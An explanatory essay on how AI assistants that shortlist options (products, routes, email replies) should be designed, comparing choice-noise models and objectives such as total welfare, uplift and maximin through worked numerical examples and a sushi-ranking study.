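# Choosing curation objectives for AI assistants that present options to diverse users

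## How a system shortlists options and people choose from them

A curator is a system that narrows a set of options to a shortlist, from which a person makes the final choice. Many AI assistants work this way when they suggest products, driving routes or draft replies to an email. The person may never consider the options left off the shortlist, so the designer has to decide what the shortlist should achieve. This is harder when one system serves many people with different wants. The designer might then aim for the largest total welfare (the sum of each user group's expected benefit, weighted by the group's share of users) or for uplift, the condition that every group does better in expectation with the shortlist than without it.

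### The two steps

Computer scientists model this arrangement in two steps. The system shows the k options it ranks highest out of m, and the person picks the one she judges best among those k. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, describe a doctor who must find the right label for a medical record and chooses from an algorithm's top k labels. If k = 1, the system in effect decides for her, while if k = m, she chooses from all the options as if the system were absent.

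Donahue and colleagues assumed that the options have one correct order, which the doctor and the algorithm are both trying to find. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), including Donahue, dropped that assumption in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. Their model suits choices such as films, where no order is correct for everybody. In the basic version of both models, the person sees the shortlist as an unordered set, which leaves out anchoring, the influence of the system's ordering on the user's own judgement.

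ChatGPT's shopping research, from November 2025, follows the two steps closely. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the user describes what she wants, answers questions about budget and features, and after a few minutes receives a guide to the top products and the trade-offs between them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First* says 10 to 15 candidates appear along the way, a figure that is not in OpenAI's announcement. According to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), in March 2026 the company extended ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons of price, reviews and features, and let merchants use their own checkouts.

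Google Maps offers routes in much the same way. Daniel (2026), in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*, announced that the app would explain the trade-offs between alternate routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic versus a faster one with a toll. In Gmail, the options are whole texts. The Suggested Replies feature places possible answers at the bottom of an email thread (Google, *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*). The user taps one and, according to Google's instructions for Android phones, can edit it before sending it.

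Most people seem to want to choose from the shortlist themselves. The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* reports that about 58 per cent of Americans said they would use AI tools for their holiday shopping in 2026, while about 7 per cent said they would let AI complete a transaction. The gap is wide, although the figures come from different surveys and paying is not quite the same as choosing.

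### Different wants, mistakes and mismatch

A person can come away from a shortlist with a poor option for several reasons, which are easy to mix up.

People want different things. Song and colleagues give the example of Alice, who prefers horror films, and Bob, who prefers comedies. Neither is making a mistake. The model groups people into user types, each making up some share of the population. Users of the same type share the same true ranking of the options, which is the order in which they actually value them.

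People also sometimes pick something other than what they would value most, a tendency called choice noise. Alice may pick the film she would like less because she has only a trailer to go by. Song and colleagues cite economic and psychological research in which people choose inconsistently from menus and sets of films. They think such noise is more likely in everyday matters, such as what to watch or how to word an email, than in politics, where people often know their own opinion. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people had difficulty putting their preferences into written prompts for an AI agent, conveyed them better through choices, and often opted for the less accurate of the two methods. These are errors in describing a preference, or in judging one's own descriptions, more than in picking from a list, but they suggest that a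 designer can't remove the difficulty by asking users what they want.

In the model, the system also has a true ranking, which is the order its training objective produces. The system may depart from that order at random, as a chatbot does when its designer sets it to vary its answers. If the system's true order differs from the user's, they have a preference mismatch. A film recommender with one fixed order must have a mismatch with Alice or Bob, and may have one with both.

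The source papers use "misalignment" for a preference mismatch, meaning only that two true rankings differ, whether they belong to a user and a system or to two users. In wider discussions of AI, the word often means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misreading her own taste does not make a person misaligned with anyone, and a system that shares her true ranking but sometimes shuffles it is aligned but noisy.

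Differences in taste are hard to tell apart from mistakes in real data, even though the two are distinct in theory. Song and colleagues worked with about 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, one ranking per person. If one diner ranks tuna above eel and another ranks eel above tuna, their tastes may differ or one of them may have made a mistake, and one ranking from each isn't enough to tell which. Song and colleagues knew of no dataset that clearly shows both differences in taste and mistakes. In their study, they treated every ranking as an accurate report of taste and added mistakes artificially.

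### The route example

Song and colleagues illustrate the model with a driver, also called Alice, and a map application. Three routes lead to her destination. Her true ranking is x₁, then x₂, then x₃, and only x₁ has any value to her. This is the top-item case, a simplified case in which each user values only her favourite option. Alice has imperfect information about the routes, and with probability 0.1 she swaps the first two and thinks x₂ is the best. She always ranks x₃ last.

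Alice takes x₁ 90% of the time when she chooses among all three routes. If the application shows her only x₁ and x₃, she always takes x₁, because her only possible error is to prefer x₂.

The application left out Alice's second-best route, x₂, and kept her worst, x₃. It therefore ranks x₃ above x₂, which is a preference mismatch with Alice. An application with her exact ranking would have shown x₁ and x₂, the pair she confuses, and she would have been right 90% of the time, the same as without any help.

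The gain depends on the application always including x₁. If it left x₁ out on one trip in ten, Alice would be back at 90%, because she can't choose a route she doesn't see. The example shows that a shortlist can help someone in this way, but because its numbers are invented, it doesn't show how often real drivers confuse their best route with only one other.

### Two models of choice noise

In the route example, Song and colleagues chose which routes Alice confuses, but a general theory needs a rule that assigns a probability to every possible mistake. Researchers mainly use two such rules, both much older than AI assistants. Under both, the user forms a noisy ranking of all m options and then picks the shortlisted option that ranks highest.

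The Mallows model, from 1957, gives a ranking s the probability

P(s) = exp(−φ · d(s, r)) / Z

where r is the user's true ranking and d(s, r) is the number of pairs of options that s puts in the wrong order. The parameter φ, which is positive, measures her accuracy, and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, a ranking becomes exponentially less likely with each pair it gets wrong. At φ = 1, every further wrong pair multiplies the probability by about 0.37. With three options, a user at that level gets the whole order right about 49% of the time and puts her favourite first about 67% of the time.

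This formula depends only on the options' positions in the true ranking. Two neighbouring options swap order with the same probability (27% at φ = 1) whether they are at the top or the bottom, and however much they differ. Options further apart swap less often, because moving one past the other usually also reverses pairs involving the options between them. At φ = 1, the first and third of three options swap order with a probability of 16%.

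The Plackett-Luce model starts from values. If option i is worth vᵢ to the user, she picks it from the options in front of her with probability

P(i) = exp(vᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/β)

where the sum runs over all of those options. The parameter β measures noise. When β is close to zero she nearly always takes the best option, and when it is very large she picks almost at random. (One sentence in the paper by Song and colleagues has this the other way round, but their formula agrees with the reading here.) The same probabilities arise if the user adds an independent random error, of a particular bell-like shape known as the Gumbel distribution, to the value of each option and takes the one with the highest total. Statisticians call the wider family of such models random utility models. Donahue and colleagues use a member of it with normally distributed errors.

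Under Plackett-Luce, users confuse options that are close in value, wherever those options rank. A user choosing between two options picks the better one 73% of the time when their values differ by one β and 95% of the time when they differ by three β. When the values are equal, the user picks each option half the time.

This difference affects what a shortlist can do. The table below gives the percentage of trips on which Alice takes x₁. The first column of figures follows Song and colleagues' description of the example. The other columns are calculated from the two formulas, with the noise in each set so that she chooses correctly 90% of the time when she sees all three routes.

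| Routes Alice sees | Route example | Mallows (φ ≈ 2.3) | Plackett-Luce, x₂ and x₃ both 2.9β below x₁ | Plackett-Luce, x₂ 2.2β and x₃ 10β below x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 90 | 91 | 95 | 90 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 100 | 98 | 95 | almost 100 |

Leaving out x₂ is clearly better than leaving out x₃ under Mallows, and also under Plackett-Luce when x₃ is by far the worst route. If x₂ and x₃ are equally poor, Plackett-Luce gives no reason to prefer dropping either one. In the route example, both are worth nothing to Alice, yet she confuses only one of them with x₁. The example therefore fits a driver who goes by resemblance or by position in a ranking, rather than one whose errors depend on value alone.

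Both formulas are assumptions rather than findings about drivers or shoppers. Donahue and colleagues say they focus on the Mallows model because it is easier to prove things about, and they check by simulation that their main results carry over to random utility. Both models also assume that the true ranking is the most likely one and that errors scatter around it. A shopper who falls for the same bad bargain every time because of its packaging or brand does not fit this assumption, so designers who expect such mistakes should be cautious with results that rest on either formula.

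### Choosing alone

In this literature, the baseline for judging whether a shortlist has helped is what the user would get by choosing alone from all m options. She can still make mistakes when choosing alone, since she is as noisy without the system as with it. In the route example, Alice's baseline is 90%, and any list that leaves her below that has harmed her, however sensible it looks. Each user type has its own baseline, and a noisier user has a lower one, which makes her easier to help.

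In the basic model, a person who does use the system can choose only from its list. Donahue and colleagues assume that she cannot reach the full set of options because she may only have enough attention for a few. They mention other arrangements, such as a vote that combines her ranking with the system's, or having her go down the system's ranking until she finds what she wants. They set these aside as more complicated and note that many would have her consider more than k options.

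The assumption that a person has no room for all m options is in some tension with the baseline, because she could not really have chosen among them all alone. This matters little with three routes, but it matters more for the assistant in Google Maps, which, as Daniel writes, draws on information about more than 300 million places. Without the assistant, someone looking for a restaurant would glance at a few and stop. A shortlist might then be better than anything she would have found and still fall short of the model's baseline.

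Real lists vary in how much they confine people. For *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), Reuters asked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, for gifts that included athletic shoes. Muse set a $60 limit to stay within the overall budget and suggested only Skechers. It showed Nike and Adidas shoes after the testers prompted it to raise the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. A shopper who did not think to ask would have been as confined as people are in the model. ChatGPT's shopping research makes the list easier to change, because users can mark products as "Not interested" or "More like this" while it is being put together.

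Shoppers can also leave the assistant. Modern Retail's *AI boosts discovery but reviews still seal the deal, new research shows* reports a survey in which only 5% of respondents said they immediately buy a product that an AI assistant recommends. The rest check platforms such as Google and Amazon first. The survey comes from a company that sells services to retailers, and it relies on self-reports. Respondents were also looking for better prices, and someone who looks for a lower price on a listed product may not have looked at any other product.

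## What to put on a shortlist for one user

A designer who wants to help one user could learn her true ranking and show her the options at the top of it. Such a list usually helps. Donahue and colleagues proved that if a user and a system share a true ranking and are equally accurate, a list of two gives her a better chance of ending up with the best option than she or the system would have alone. (The proof uses Mallows noise and assumes that the system's ordering doesn't sway her.)

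However, copying the user's ranking is not always the most useful way to choose a shortlist. In the route example, Alice confused the top two routes in her ranking, so seeing only those two helped her no more than seeing all three. Song and colleagues worked out when a different ranking serves a user better. They start with a simple mismatch, in which the system's ranking is the user's ranking with two options swapped.

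### Swapping two options

Suppose a diner prefers tuna to eel, and a system recommends sushi to her. One version of the system ranks tuna above eel, as she does. In a second version, tuna and eel have changed places and everything else is the same. Song and colleagues proved that the second version lowers the chance that she ends up with tuna and raises the chance of every other option, including those that did not move. (If she cannot tell tuna and eel apart at all, some of these chances stay the same.)

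The proof sorts the possible shortlists by whether they contain tuna and eel. Lists with both or neither are equally likely in both versions, so they don't affect the comparison. Each list with tuna but not eel is paired with the same list with eel in tuna's place. The tuna list is the more likely of the two in the first version, and the eel list is more likely in the second.

The diner therefore sees and picks tuna less often and eel more often. If salmon is on both twins, it now competes with eel more often than with tuna. She likes eel less than tuna, so her noisy ranking is more likely to put salmon ahead of eel than ahead of tuna. A system without noise always shows the same list, so the swap matters only if it puts eel on the list and takes tuna off.

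The diner always picks something, so whatever probability tuna loses goes to the other options. If tuna and eel are both worthless to her, the swap helps her, because she sometimes picks something she likes instead of tuna. If tuna is her favourite, the swap hurts her, because the probability goes to options she values less. If tuna is in the middle, some of the probability goes to better options and some to worse ones, and the outcome depends on their values and on how noisy her choices are.

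### The best and worst rankings in the top-item case

In the top-item case, where only the favourite has any value, these results are enough to find the best ranking. From any starting ranking, swapping the favourite with whatever stands first helps the user. Once the favourite is first, swapping two other options that stand in the same order as in her own ranking also helps, because both are worthless to her. Repeating this until no such pair remains gives the ranking (x₁, xₘ, …, x₂), with her favourite first and everything else in the reverse of her order.

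The same steps in the opposite direction lead to the worst ranking, (x₂, …, xₘ, x₁), which puts her second choice first and her favourite last. If she has several equally good favourites and values nothing else, the best ranking puts all of them first and reverses the order of the rest.

A system that follows the best ranking without noise, and has room for two options, will show the user her favourite and her least favourite. Only her favourite is of any use to her, so the second option can only lead her to choose wrongly, and her least favourite does this least often.

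A system that knew a user's favourite for certain could show only that option, and she would always get it. Song and colleagues assume a fixed list length. Their result is useful when the list needs a second option anyway, for instance because the app always shows several or because the system sometimes gets the favourite wrong.

*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) also advises against simply copying the user's likely tastes, but for a different reason. Its model accounts for the effort people spend telling an AI shopping assistant what they want and searching through its suggestions. It concludes that the assistant should, if possible, draw its suggestions from a suitably "tilted" version of those tastes.

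### An example with three options

Suppose a user chooses among three options with Mallows noise and exp(−φ) = 1/2, so each wrong pair halves a ranking's probability. If the correct order has a weight of 1, the two rankings with one wrong pair have a weight of 1/2 each, the two with two wrong pairs have 1/4 each, and the completely reversed ranking has 1/8. The weights add up to 2.625.

- Choosing alone, she picks her favourite if it comes first in her noisy ranking. The chance is (1 + 1/2) / 2.625, or 57%.
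- From a list of her favourite and the runner-up, she picks her favourite if it ranks above the runner-up. The chance is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 2.625, or 67%.
- From a list of her favourite and the weakest option, the chance is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 2.625, or 76%.

Both lists help her, and the one that differs from her ranking helps about twice as much. These figures assume the system always shows the same pair. If the system is as noisy as she is, she gets her favourite 60% of the time when it copies her ranking, 63% when it uses the best ranking and 30% when it uses the worst. The advantage of the best ranking over a copy falls from almost ten percentage points to three.

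The advantage also depends on the runner-up being worthless. Suppose instead that the favourite is worth 1, the runner-up v, and the weakest option 0. The list with the runner-up is then worth 2/3 + v/3 on average, because she gets v whenever she misses her favourite. The list with the weakest option is still worth 16/21, or about 0.76. The two lists are equal when v = 2/7, or about 0.29, and above that, copying her ranking is better. When v is more than 2/3, the list with the weakest option is worse than no list, since she would get 4/7 + 2v/7 on average by choosing alone.

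When a list of two includes the user's favourite, the other option reduces the value she can expect by the chance that she picks it times the value she loses if she does. In this example, she picks the runner-up by mistake 33% of the time when it is the other option, and loses 1 − v. When the weakest option is on the list instead, she picks it 24% of the time and loses all of the favourite's value. A good second option is therefore one she seldom picks by mistake or one that is nearly as good to her as her favourite.

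The next table shows the same calculation for a noisier user and a more accurate one. The three middle columns give the percentage of choices in which the user picks her favourite.

| exp(−φ) | Choosing alone | Favourite and runner-up | Favourite and weakest | Value of the runner-up above which copying is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (very noisy) | 37 | 53 | 54 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 67 | 76 | 0.29 |
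| 0.1 (accurate) | 90 | 91 | 98 | 0.81 |

A very noisy user picks almost at random from any pair, so a pair in which both options have some value is better for her. An accurate user rarely mistakes the weakest option for her favourite, so the mismatched list is better for her unless the runner-up is nearly as good as the favourite.

### When a mismatch helps and when it hurts

Song and colleagues extended these results to longer sets of options, in which the swapped options can have any value. For lists of two under Mallows noise, a swap is certain to hurt the user if

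v₁ − vᵢ ≤ (vᵢ − vⱼ) · exp(−φΔ) / (1 − exp(−φΔ))

Here v₁ is the value of her favourite, vᵢ the value of the option that the swap moves down, and vⱼ the value of the one it moves up. Δ is the number of places between those two in her own ranking. (The published formula has Δ where vᵢ − vⱼ stands here, but the proof needs the difference in value.)

The left side is small when the option that moves down is nearly as good as her favourite. The fraction on the right is large when her choices are very noisy. A mismatch therefore hurts people whose choices are very noisy and people with several options close to the best. A swap can also hurt someone when the condition isn't met. In the three-option example, harm begins when the runner-up is worth 0.29 times as much as the favourite, but the condition guarantees harm only once it is worth 0.5 times as much.

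A mismatch helps when one option is far more valuable than both of the swapped ones, provided the user is reasonably accurate and the swapped options are clearly apart in her ranking. Song and colleagues illustrate this with four options worth 100, 2, 1 and 1 to a user with φ = 1. Two systems each show two options picked at random from the top three of their rankings, with the top two being the most likely pair. One system copies her ranking, while the other swaps the second and third options.

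The mismatched system is better for her. When she sees the option worth 100 beside the second option, which is worth 2, she picks the better one 73% of the time, and the list is worth about 74 on average. When she sees it beside the third option, which is worth 1, she picks the better one 84% of the time, and the list is worth about 85. The mismatched system shows the pair with the third option more often. By the same calculation, it would remain better for her until the second option was worth about 43.

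Under Plackett-Luce noise, a user's choices depend on differences in value rather than position. Song and colleagues show that a swap hurts if the favourite is worth at most 1.27β more than the option that moves up, where β is the user's noise. Their proof uses the value she loses on average when a second option is listed with her favourite. This loss is small if the second option is only slightly worse, because picking it does little harm, and also if it is far worse, because she almost never picks it. The loss is largest when the second option is about 1.3β below the favourite, where she picks it about 22% of the time. So a mismatch can help under Plackett-Luce too, if it replaces an option near that point with a much worse one.

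These conditions do not give a single ranking of all systems. Song and colleagues compared two systems for a set of ten options, one that copied the user's ranking and one that kept her first five in order and reversed the other five. Which system served her better depended on her accuracy and the systems' accuracy.

### Simulations with less extreme values

Few people care about only one option, so Song and colleagues simulated a user with four options whose values fell by a constant factor from each place in her ranking to the next, and varied that factor. The system showed her two options, and both its ranking and hers had Mallows noise with φ = 0.5.

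When the user valued the options almost equally, the system's ranking hardly mattered. When her values fell moderately from one option to the next, a copy of her ranking was best. When they fell steeply, every other ranking that kept her favourite first did better than the copy, and the one that reversed the rest did best. The top-item result therefore holds approximately for a user who gives the other options some value, as long as she values her favourite much more.

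The gains were small. Plots in the conference version of the paper by Song and colleagues show them reaching about 0.03 on a scale where the favourite is worth about 1 when the fall is steepest. In the limiting case where only the favourite has value, the Mallows formula gives the user a 46% chance of getting it when she chooses alone, 49% when the system copies her ranking and 52% when it uses the best ranking. If the system copies her ranking but puts the runner-up ahead of the favourite, the chance drops to 39%, which is worse than choosing alone.

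The contrast is greater under Plackett-Luce noise, where Song and colleagues found gains of less than 0.01 and losses of up to about 0.7. The losses are large because, when values fall steeply, the system nearly always shows its own top option and fills the other place almost at random. If its top option is the wrong one, the user's favourite is often missing. A designer gains far more by getting the favourite onto the list than by choosing the right option to accompany it.

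### How people confuse options

The top-item result holds only if the user's mistakes are mostly between options ranked close together. Under the Plackett-Luce model, equally worthless options are interchangeable, so the reversed ranking is no better for her than a copy of her own.

The Mallows model is right in the top-item case only if a user's mistakes follow some order among options that are all worth nothing to her. This is plausible for a traveller who has to catch a train. A route that misses it by two minutes and one that misses it by an hour are both worth nothing to her, but if she judges routes by a rough estimate of travel time, she will mistake the first for a good route much more often. It is less plausible for someone choosing a film, who has no similar reason to mistake one dull film for her favourite more often than another equally dull one.

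Two options can also be close in a ranking but have dissimilar features. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes a model of choice in which, for a given difference in value, options are easier to compare when their features are more similar. The model divides the difference in value by a measure of how dissimilar the options are, and people make fewer mistakes when this ratio is higher.

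A driver can easily reject a route that matches her favourite except for an extra detour. She may find it much harder to weigh a toll motorway against a slower free road, even if the difference in value to her is the same. A designer who removes near-duplicates of the favourite to prevent mistakes might therefore remove the options that people reject most easily and keep the ones that confuse them.

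In the same model, lists of more than two options can systematically distort choices, because a third option can change how people choose between the other two. Neither Mallows nor Plackett-Luce allows for this, because in both, removing an option leaves the order of the others unchanged.

There is some field evidence on how accurately people predict what they will like. MovieLens, a film recommendation site, asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 551 of these guesses, from 277 members who rated the films at least a day later. When a member later gave two films different ratings, the guesses had correctly predicted which would be rated higher in 72% of cases.

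This is close to the accuracy of the user in the three-option example, who gets 67% of neighbouring pairs right and 76% of pairs two places apart, so the noise in that example is plausible. But the 72% covers all pairs that a member rated differently, so we can infer little from it about whether mistakes cluster on near neighbours. It also comes from films that people went on to watch and rate, which were mostly not a random selection. Some of the errors may also be in the later ratings, since people can rate the same film differently on different days.

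The same data show how well systems predict what people like. MovieLens's own predictions ordered the pairs correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained were right 64% to 67% of the time. Among the films that MovieLens ranked in a member's top hundred, its predictions were again right 56% of the time, compared with 70% for the member's own guesses.

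Leaving out the runner-up is risky if the system might have ranked it and the favourite in the wrong order. Suppose that in the three-option example only the favourite has value, and the system can identify the weakest option but may be wrong about which of the other two is the favourite. If it shows both of those, the user gets her favourite 67% of the time, whichever it is. If it shows its predicted favourite and the weakest option, she gets her favourite 76% of the time when the prediction is right and never when it is wrong. The second list is better only if the prediction is right more than 87.5% of the time. If it is right less than 75% of the time, the user would do better choosing alone than from the second list.

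Ordering two films is a different task from identifying a favourite, and a film that comes second is rarely worthless. Still, none of the recommenders in the MovieLens comparison came near 87.5% accuracy. A system that falls well short of that figure should usually keep both leading candidates on the list, even if the user sometimes confuses them.

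## Total welfare or a gain for every user

When several user types share one shortlist, an option that helps one type takes a place that could have gone to an option that helps another. The designer needs a rule for weighing one type's benefit against another's. With a single type, no such rule is needed, because the list that gives users of that type the most benefit also improves most on what they would get by choosing alone.

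### Four objectives

Let pᵢ be the share of users of type i, uᵢ the expected benefit of a user of this type with the system, and aᵢ her expected benefit when choosing alone. Her benefit is the value of the option she ends up with, and the expectation averages over her possible mistakes and any randomness in the system.

Total welfare is the weighted sum

W = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ

and uplift is the condition

uᵢ > aᵢ for every type i

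A designer could also maximise the share of users who gain, which is the sum of pᵢ over the types for which uᵢ > aᵢ. Under a fourth objective, maximin, the designer chooses the system with the largest minᵢ uᵢ, the benefit to the type that benefits least.

Unlike the other three, uplift only separates systems that pass from systems that fail, so a designer who adopts it still needs a way to choose among those that pass. In one simulation, Song and colleagues look for the highest total welfare possible while every type gains.

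Maximin works poorly when some users like none of the options, because their low benefit determines the result whatever the system does. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg avoid this in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* by dividing each user's benefit by the benefit she would get from her favorite option. A user then counts as badly served only if the system could have done much better for her.

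### An example with three types

Suppose there are ten options and the list has room for two. Half of the users want option A, 30% want B and 20% want C. Each user values her favourite at 1 and every other option at 0.

Each user picks an option with a probability proportional to its weight, so she sometimes makes a mistake. Her favourite has a weight of 3 and every other option has a weight of 1. (This is the Plackett-Luce model with β ≈ 0.91.) Choosing alone from ten options, she picks her favourite with a probability of 3/12, or 25%, and this rises to 3/4, or 75%, when she chooses from a pair that contains it.

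| Options shown | Type A (50%) | Type B (30%) | Type C (20%) | Total welfare | Share who gain | Smallest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 80% | 0 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 70% | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 50% | 0 |
| A and an option nobody wants | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 50% | 0 |

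The list {A, B} has the highest total welfare and benefits the most people, but it gives type C users nothing, when they would have found their favourite a quarter of the time on their own. No fixed pair can satisfy uplift, because a pair cannot include all three favourites. By the maximin standard, every fixed pair is worse than having no system. The next section considers systems that vary their list between occasions, which have more possibilities.

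### Arguments for and against total welfare

If someone has to approve a system before she learns whether she is type A (50% chance), type B (30%) or type C (20%), her expected benefit equals the total welfare. With {A, B} she has a 60% chance of getting her favourite, compared with 25% if there is no system. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning in the 1950s to defend utilitarianism.

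For a single choice, the argument holds even for a very cautious person. She either gets her favourite or doesn't, so a 60% chance is better than a 25% chance however much she dislikes risk. The argument is weaker if she will use the system for years and remain the same type. She then faces a 20% chance of never getting her favourite, and might accept a lower average to avoid that. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing rules without knowing their own position, and he thought they would give priority to whoever ends up worst off, which is closer to maximin.

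It therefore matters whether the same people lose every time. A person may have common tastes in restaurants and unusual tastes in films. If a system maximises total welfare in both, she loses on films but gains on restaurants, and may well gain overall. Someone whose tastes are unusual in everything has no such gains to offset the losses.

To calculate total welfare, the designer also has to compare benefits between people. The example assumes that a type C user values C as much as a type A user values A. If type C users valued their favourite at more than 1.5 and still chose with the same weights, {A, C} would have a higher total than {A, B}. The designer cannot learn from rankings how strongly users value their favourites, because two people can rank the options identically even if one cares much more than the other about which option they get.

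Throughout their study, Song and colleagues similarly assume that all users are equally "picky", meaning that every user values her first choice as much as other users value theirs, and likewise for second choices and so on. They say they need this assumption to keep the mathematics tractable, but that it is probably false because some people would be happy with any of several options while others are much more selective.

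The most common objection to maximising total welfare is that it can sacrifice a small group. Song and colleagues describe a population in which 99% of users are of one type and 1% are of another, with completely different preferences. A system that maximises total welfare then follows the majority's preferences entirely and harms the minority.

This happens only if the majority has some use for every place on the list. If the 99% valued a single option, the minority's favourite could take second place without making anyone worse off. But the majority may have a second option it quite likes. If replacing that option with the minority's favourite would raise each minority user's benefit by 0.75, total welfare favours the replacement only if it lowers each majority user's benefit by less than 0.75/99, or about 0.008. A large gain for each minority user can therefore be outweighed by a loss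 that majority users might not notice.

### Arguments for and against uplift

Uplift compares each user only with herself. If type C users valued their favourite at 5 instead of 1, their benefit with the system and their benefit alone would both be five times as large, so whether the system helps them would not change. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide whether one user's satisfaction counts for more than another's, but still has to know how much each user prefers her first choice to her second, because the user sometimes gets one and sometimes the other.

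The condition also gives every type of user a reason to accept the system, since none would be better off without it, at least on average. This matters most when people cannot avoid the system, for instance because their employer chose it or because it is built into an app they need for something else. Users who can leave may do so if the system makes them worse off, but they would first have to notice.

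However, uplift lets a small group block a large gain. For example, a system might raise the benefit of 99% of users from 0.25 to 0.75 and lower that of the other 1% from 0.25 to 0.24. It would fail uplift despite a total welfare of about 0.745, while a system that raises everyone from 0.25 to 0.26 would pass. Most people would probably choose the first system, even if they didn't know which group they would be in.

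Uplift also requires an improvement for every type. A type that never makes mistakes already gets its favourite every time, so if even one such type exists, no system can satisfy uplift. A designer who wants to use the condition in practice would have to weaken it to require only that no type lose, or that no type lose more than some small amount.

Uplift also requires less of the system for users who know little about the options and so choose badly by themselves. A person who picks at random from ten options finds her favourite 10% of the time. Raising this to 11% satisfies uplift for her, although showing her a pair that contains her favourite would give her a 50% chance. For a type C user in the example, the system has to provide more than a 25% chance.

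Maximin doesn't have this problem, because it ignores how well people choose alone, but it can leave people who choose well much worse off. Suppose one type of user finds its favourite 90% of the time alone and another finds it 10% of the time. Under maximin, a system that gives both types a 50% chance is better than letting them choose alone, because it raises the smallest benefit from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the first type loses almost half its benefit.

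Whether a system satisfies uplift also depends on how the designer divides users into types. In the example, a designer who failed to distinguish type B from type C would see one group making up half of the population. With {A, B}, this group's average benefit is 0.45, well above the 0.25 it would get alone, so the system appears to satisfy uplift even though two fifths of the group get nothing. Dividing the population more finely can make the condition harder to meet, but never easier. Total welfare stays the same however the designer groups the users.

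### Compared with what?

Both uplift and the share of users who gain depend on the baseline. Song and colleagues use a baseline in which the user chooses without an assistant, which makes sense if she would otherwise have no help. It is less convincing when she could easily open another assistant.

Suppose a rival assistant shows {A, C}. Compared with using the rival, using an assistant that shows {A, B} leaves type A users equally well off, while type B users gain 0.75 and type C users lose 0.75. Compared with choosing alone, type C users lose only 0.25. The harm to them therefore looks three times as large when the rival is the baseline.

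The rival may also remove the harm altogether. If type B users go to the first assistant and type C users go to the second, everyone has a 75% chance of getting their favourite, although neither assistant satisfies uplift by itself. This works only if people can tell which assistant suits them. Type C users might not find out, since the assistant that leaves out C never shows them that option.

When a designer replaces an existing system, users may judge the new one by what they had before. This baseline favours whatever list came first. Once the system shows {A, B}, changing to any other fixed pair makes type A or type B users worse off, so a designer who promised never to leave anyone worse off than they are now could not change the pair. If the list had started as {A, C}, the designer would have had to keep {A, C} under the same promise.

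A related standard, complementarity, requires a person and a system together to do better than either would alone. In the example, a system that decided for everyone would pick A, so type A users would always get their favourite. {A, B} therefore fails the standard for them, although its total welfare is higher (0.60 compared with 0.50). Song and colleagues think complementarity fits tasks with a correct answer, such as a diagnosis, better than matters of taste, where a system acting alone has no single level of performance.

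Greenwood and colleagues compare each user's outcome with the best the platform could do for that user if it ignored everyone else. This baseline is much more demanding than choosing alone. The best possible pair gives a type C user 0.75, so raising her from 0.25 to 0.26 would satisfy uplift but give her only about a third of that maximum.

How well users do when choosing alone is still the right baseline for deciding whether to offer a system at all, but beating that baseline is weak evidence that the system is as good as it should be.

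### What a guarantee costs

Song and colleagues used a simulation with six options to measure how much requiring uplift reduces total welfare. All users ranked the same three options highest and differed only in how they ordered those three, which gave six types of user. Each user's options were worth 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0, from first place to last. The researchers varied the users' accuracy and how evenly the population was spread over the six types.

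Requiring uplift lowered the highest possible total welfare, mainly when one type dominated the population. The largest drop was from 0.989 to 0.954, for users with Mallows noise at φ = 1. According to the Mallows formula, these users would get 0.916 by choosing alone, so the requirement removes 0.035 of the 0.073 that the system could add, or almost half.

The same formula shows where the loss comes from. The options are numbered x₁ to x₆ in the order that the largest type, about 91% of the population, ranks them. If the system shows three options, the best list without the guarantee is x₁, x₂ and x₆, with a calculated total of 0.990, and the best fixed list with the guarantee is x₁, x₂ and x₃, with a total of 0.955. Both totals match the published figures almost exactly.

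| Place of x₃ in the user's ranking | Share of users | Choosing alone | x₁, x₂ and x₆ | x₁, x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 95.0% | 0.916 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| Second | 4.7% | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.955 |
| First | 0.2% | 0.916 | 0.851 | 0.955 |

For most users, x₁ and x₂ are both worth 1, so the third option on the list can only mislead them. They hardly ever pick x₆ by mistake, but they pick x₃ about 9% of the time when it is listed, and lose half the value when they do. The weakest option was a good companion for a single user's favourite for the same reason. The other users want x₃ on the list because it is worth 1 to them.

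The guarantee therefore halves the gain of 95% of users, from 0.078 to 0.039. In return, the 4.7% of users who would have lost 0.002 and the roughly one in 400 who would have lost 0.065 also gain 0.039. Someone who cares about total welfare will think this a bad trade-off, but someone who cares about equal treatment can reply that every type now gains by the same amount and that the majority still does better than it would alone.

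### The sushi study

Song and colleagues also compared objectives using the sushi rankings mentioned earlier. To keep the computation manageable, they used only five of the ten kinds of sushi and treated each of the 120 possible orders as a user type. They assigned values of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 from first place to last (the Borda count) and added Mallows noise to simulate mistakes. The system showed everyone the same three kinds.

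The study compared three menus. The first maximised total welfare. The second maximised the number of people who did better than they would by choosing from all five kinds. The third, called the majority's menu, consisted of the top three kinds in the most common ranking. Only 126 participants (2.5%) gave exactly that ranking, and it took the 33 most common rankings to cover half of the participants.

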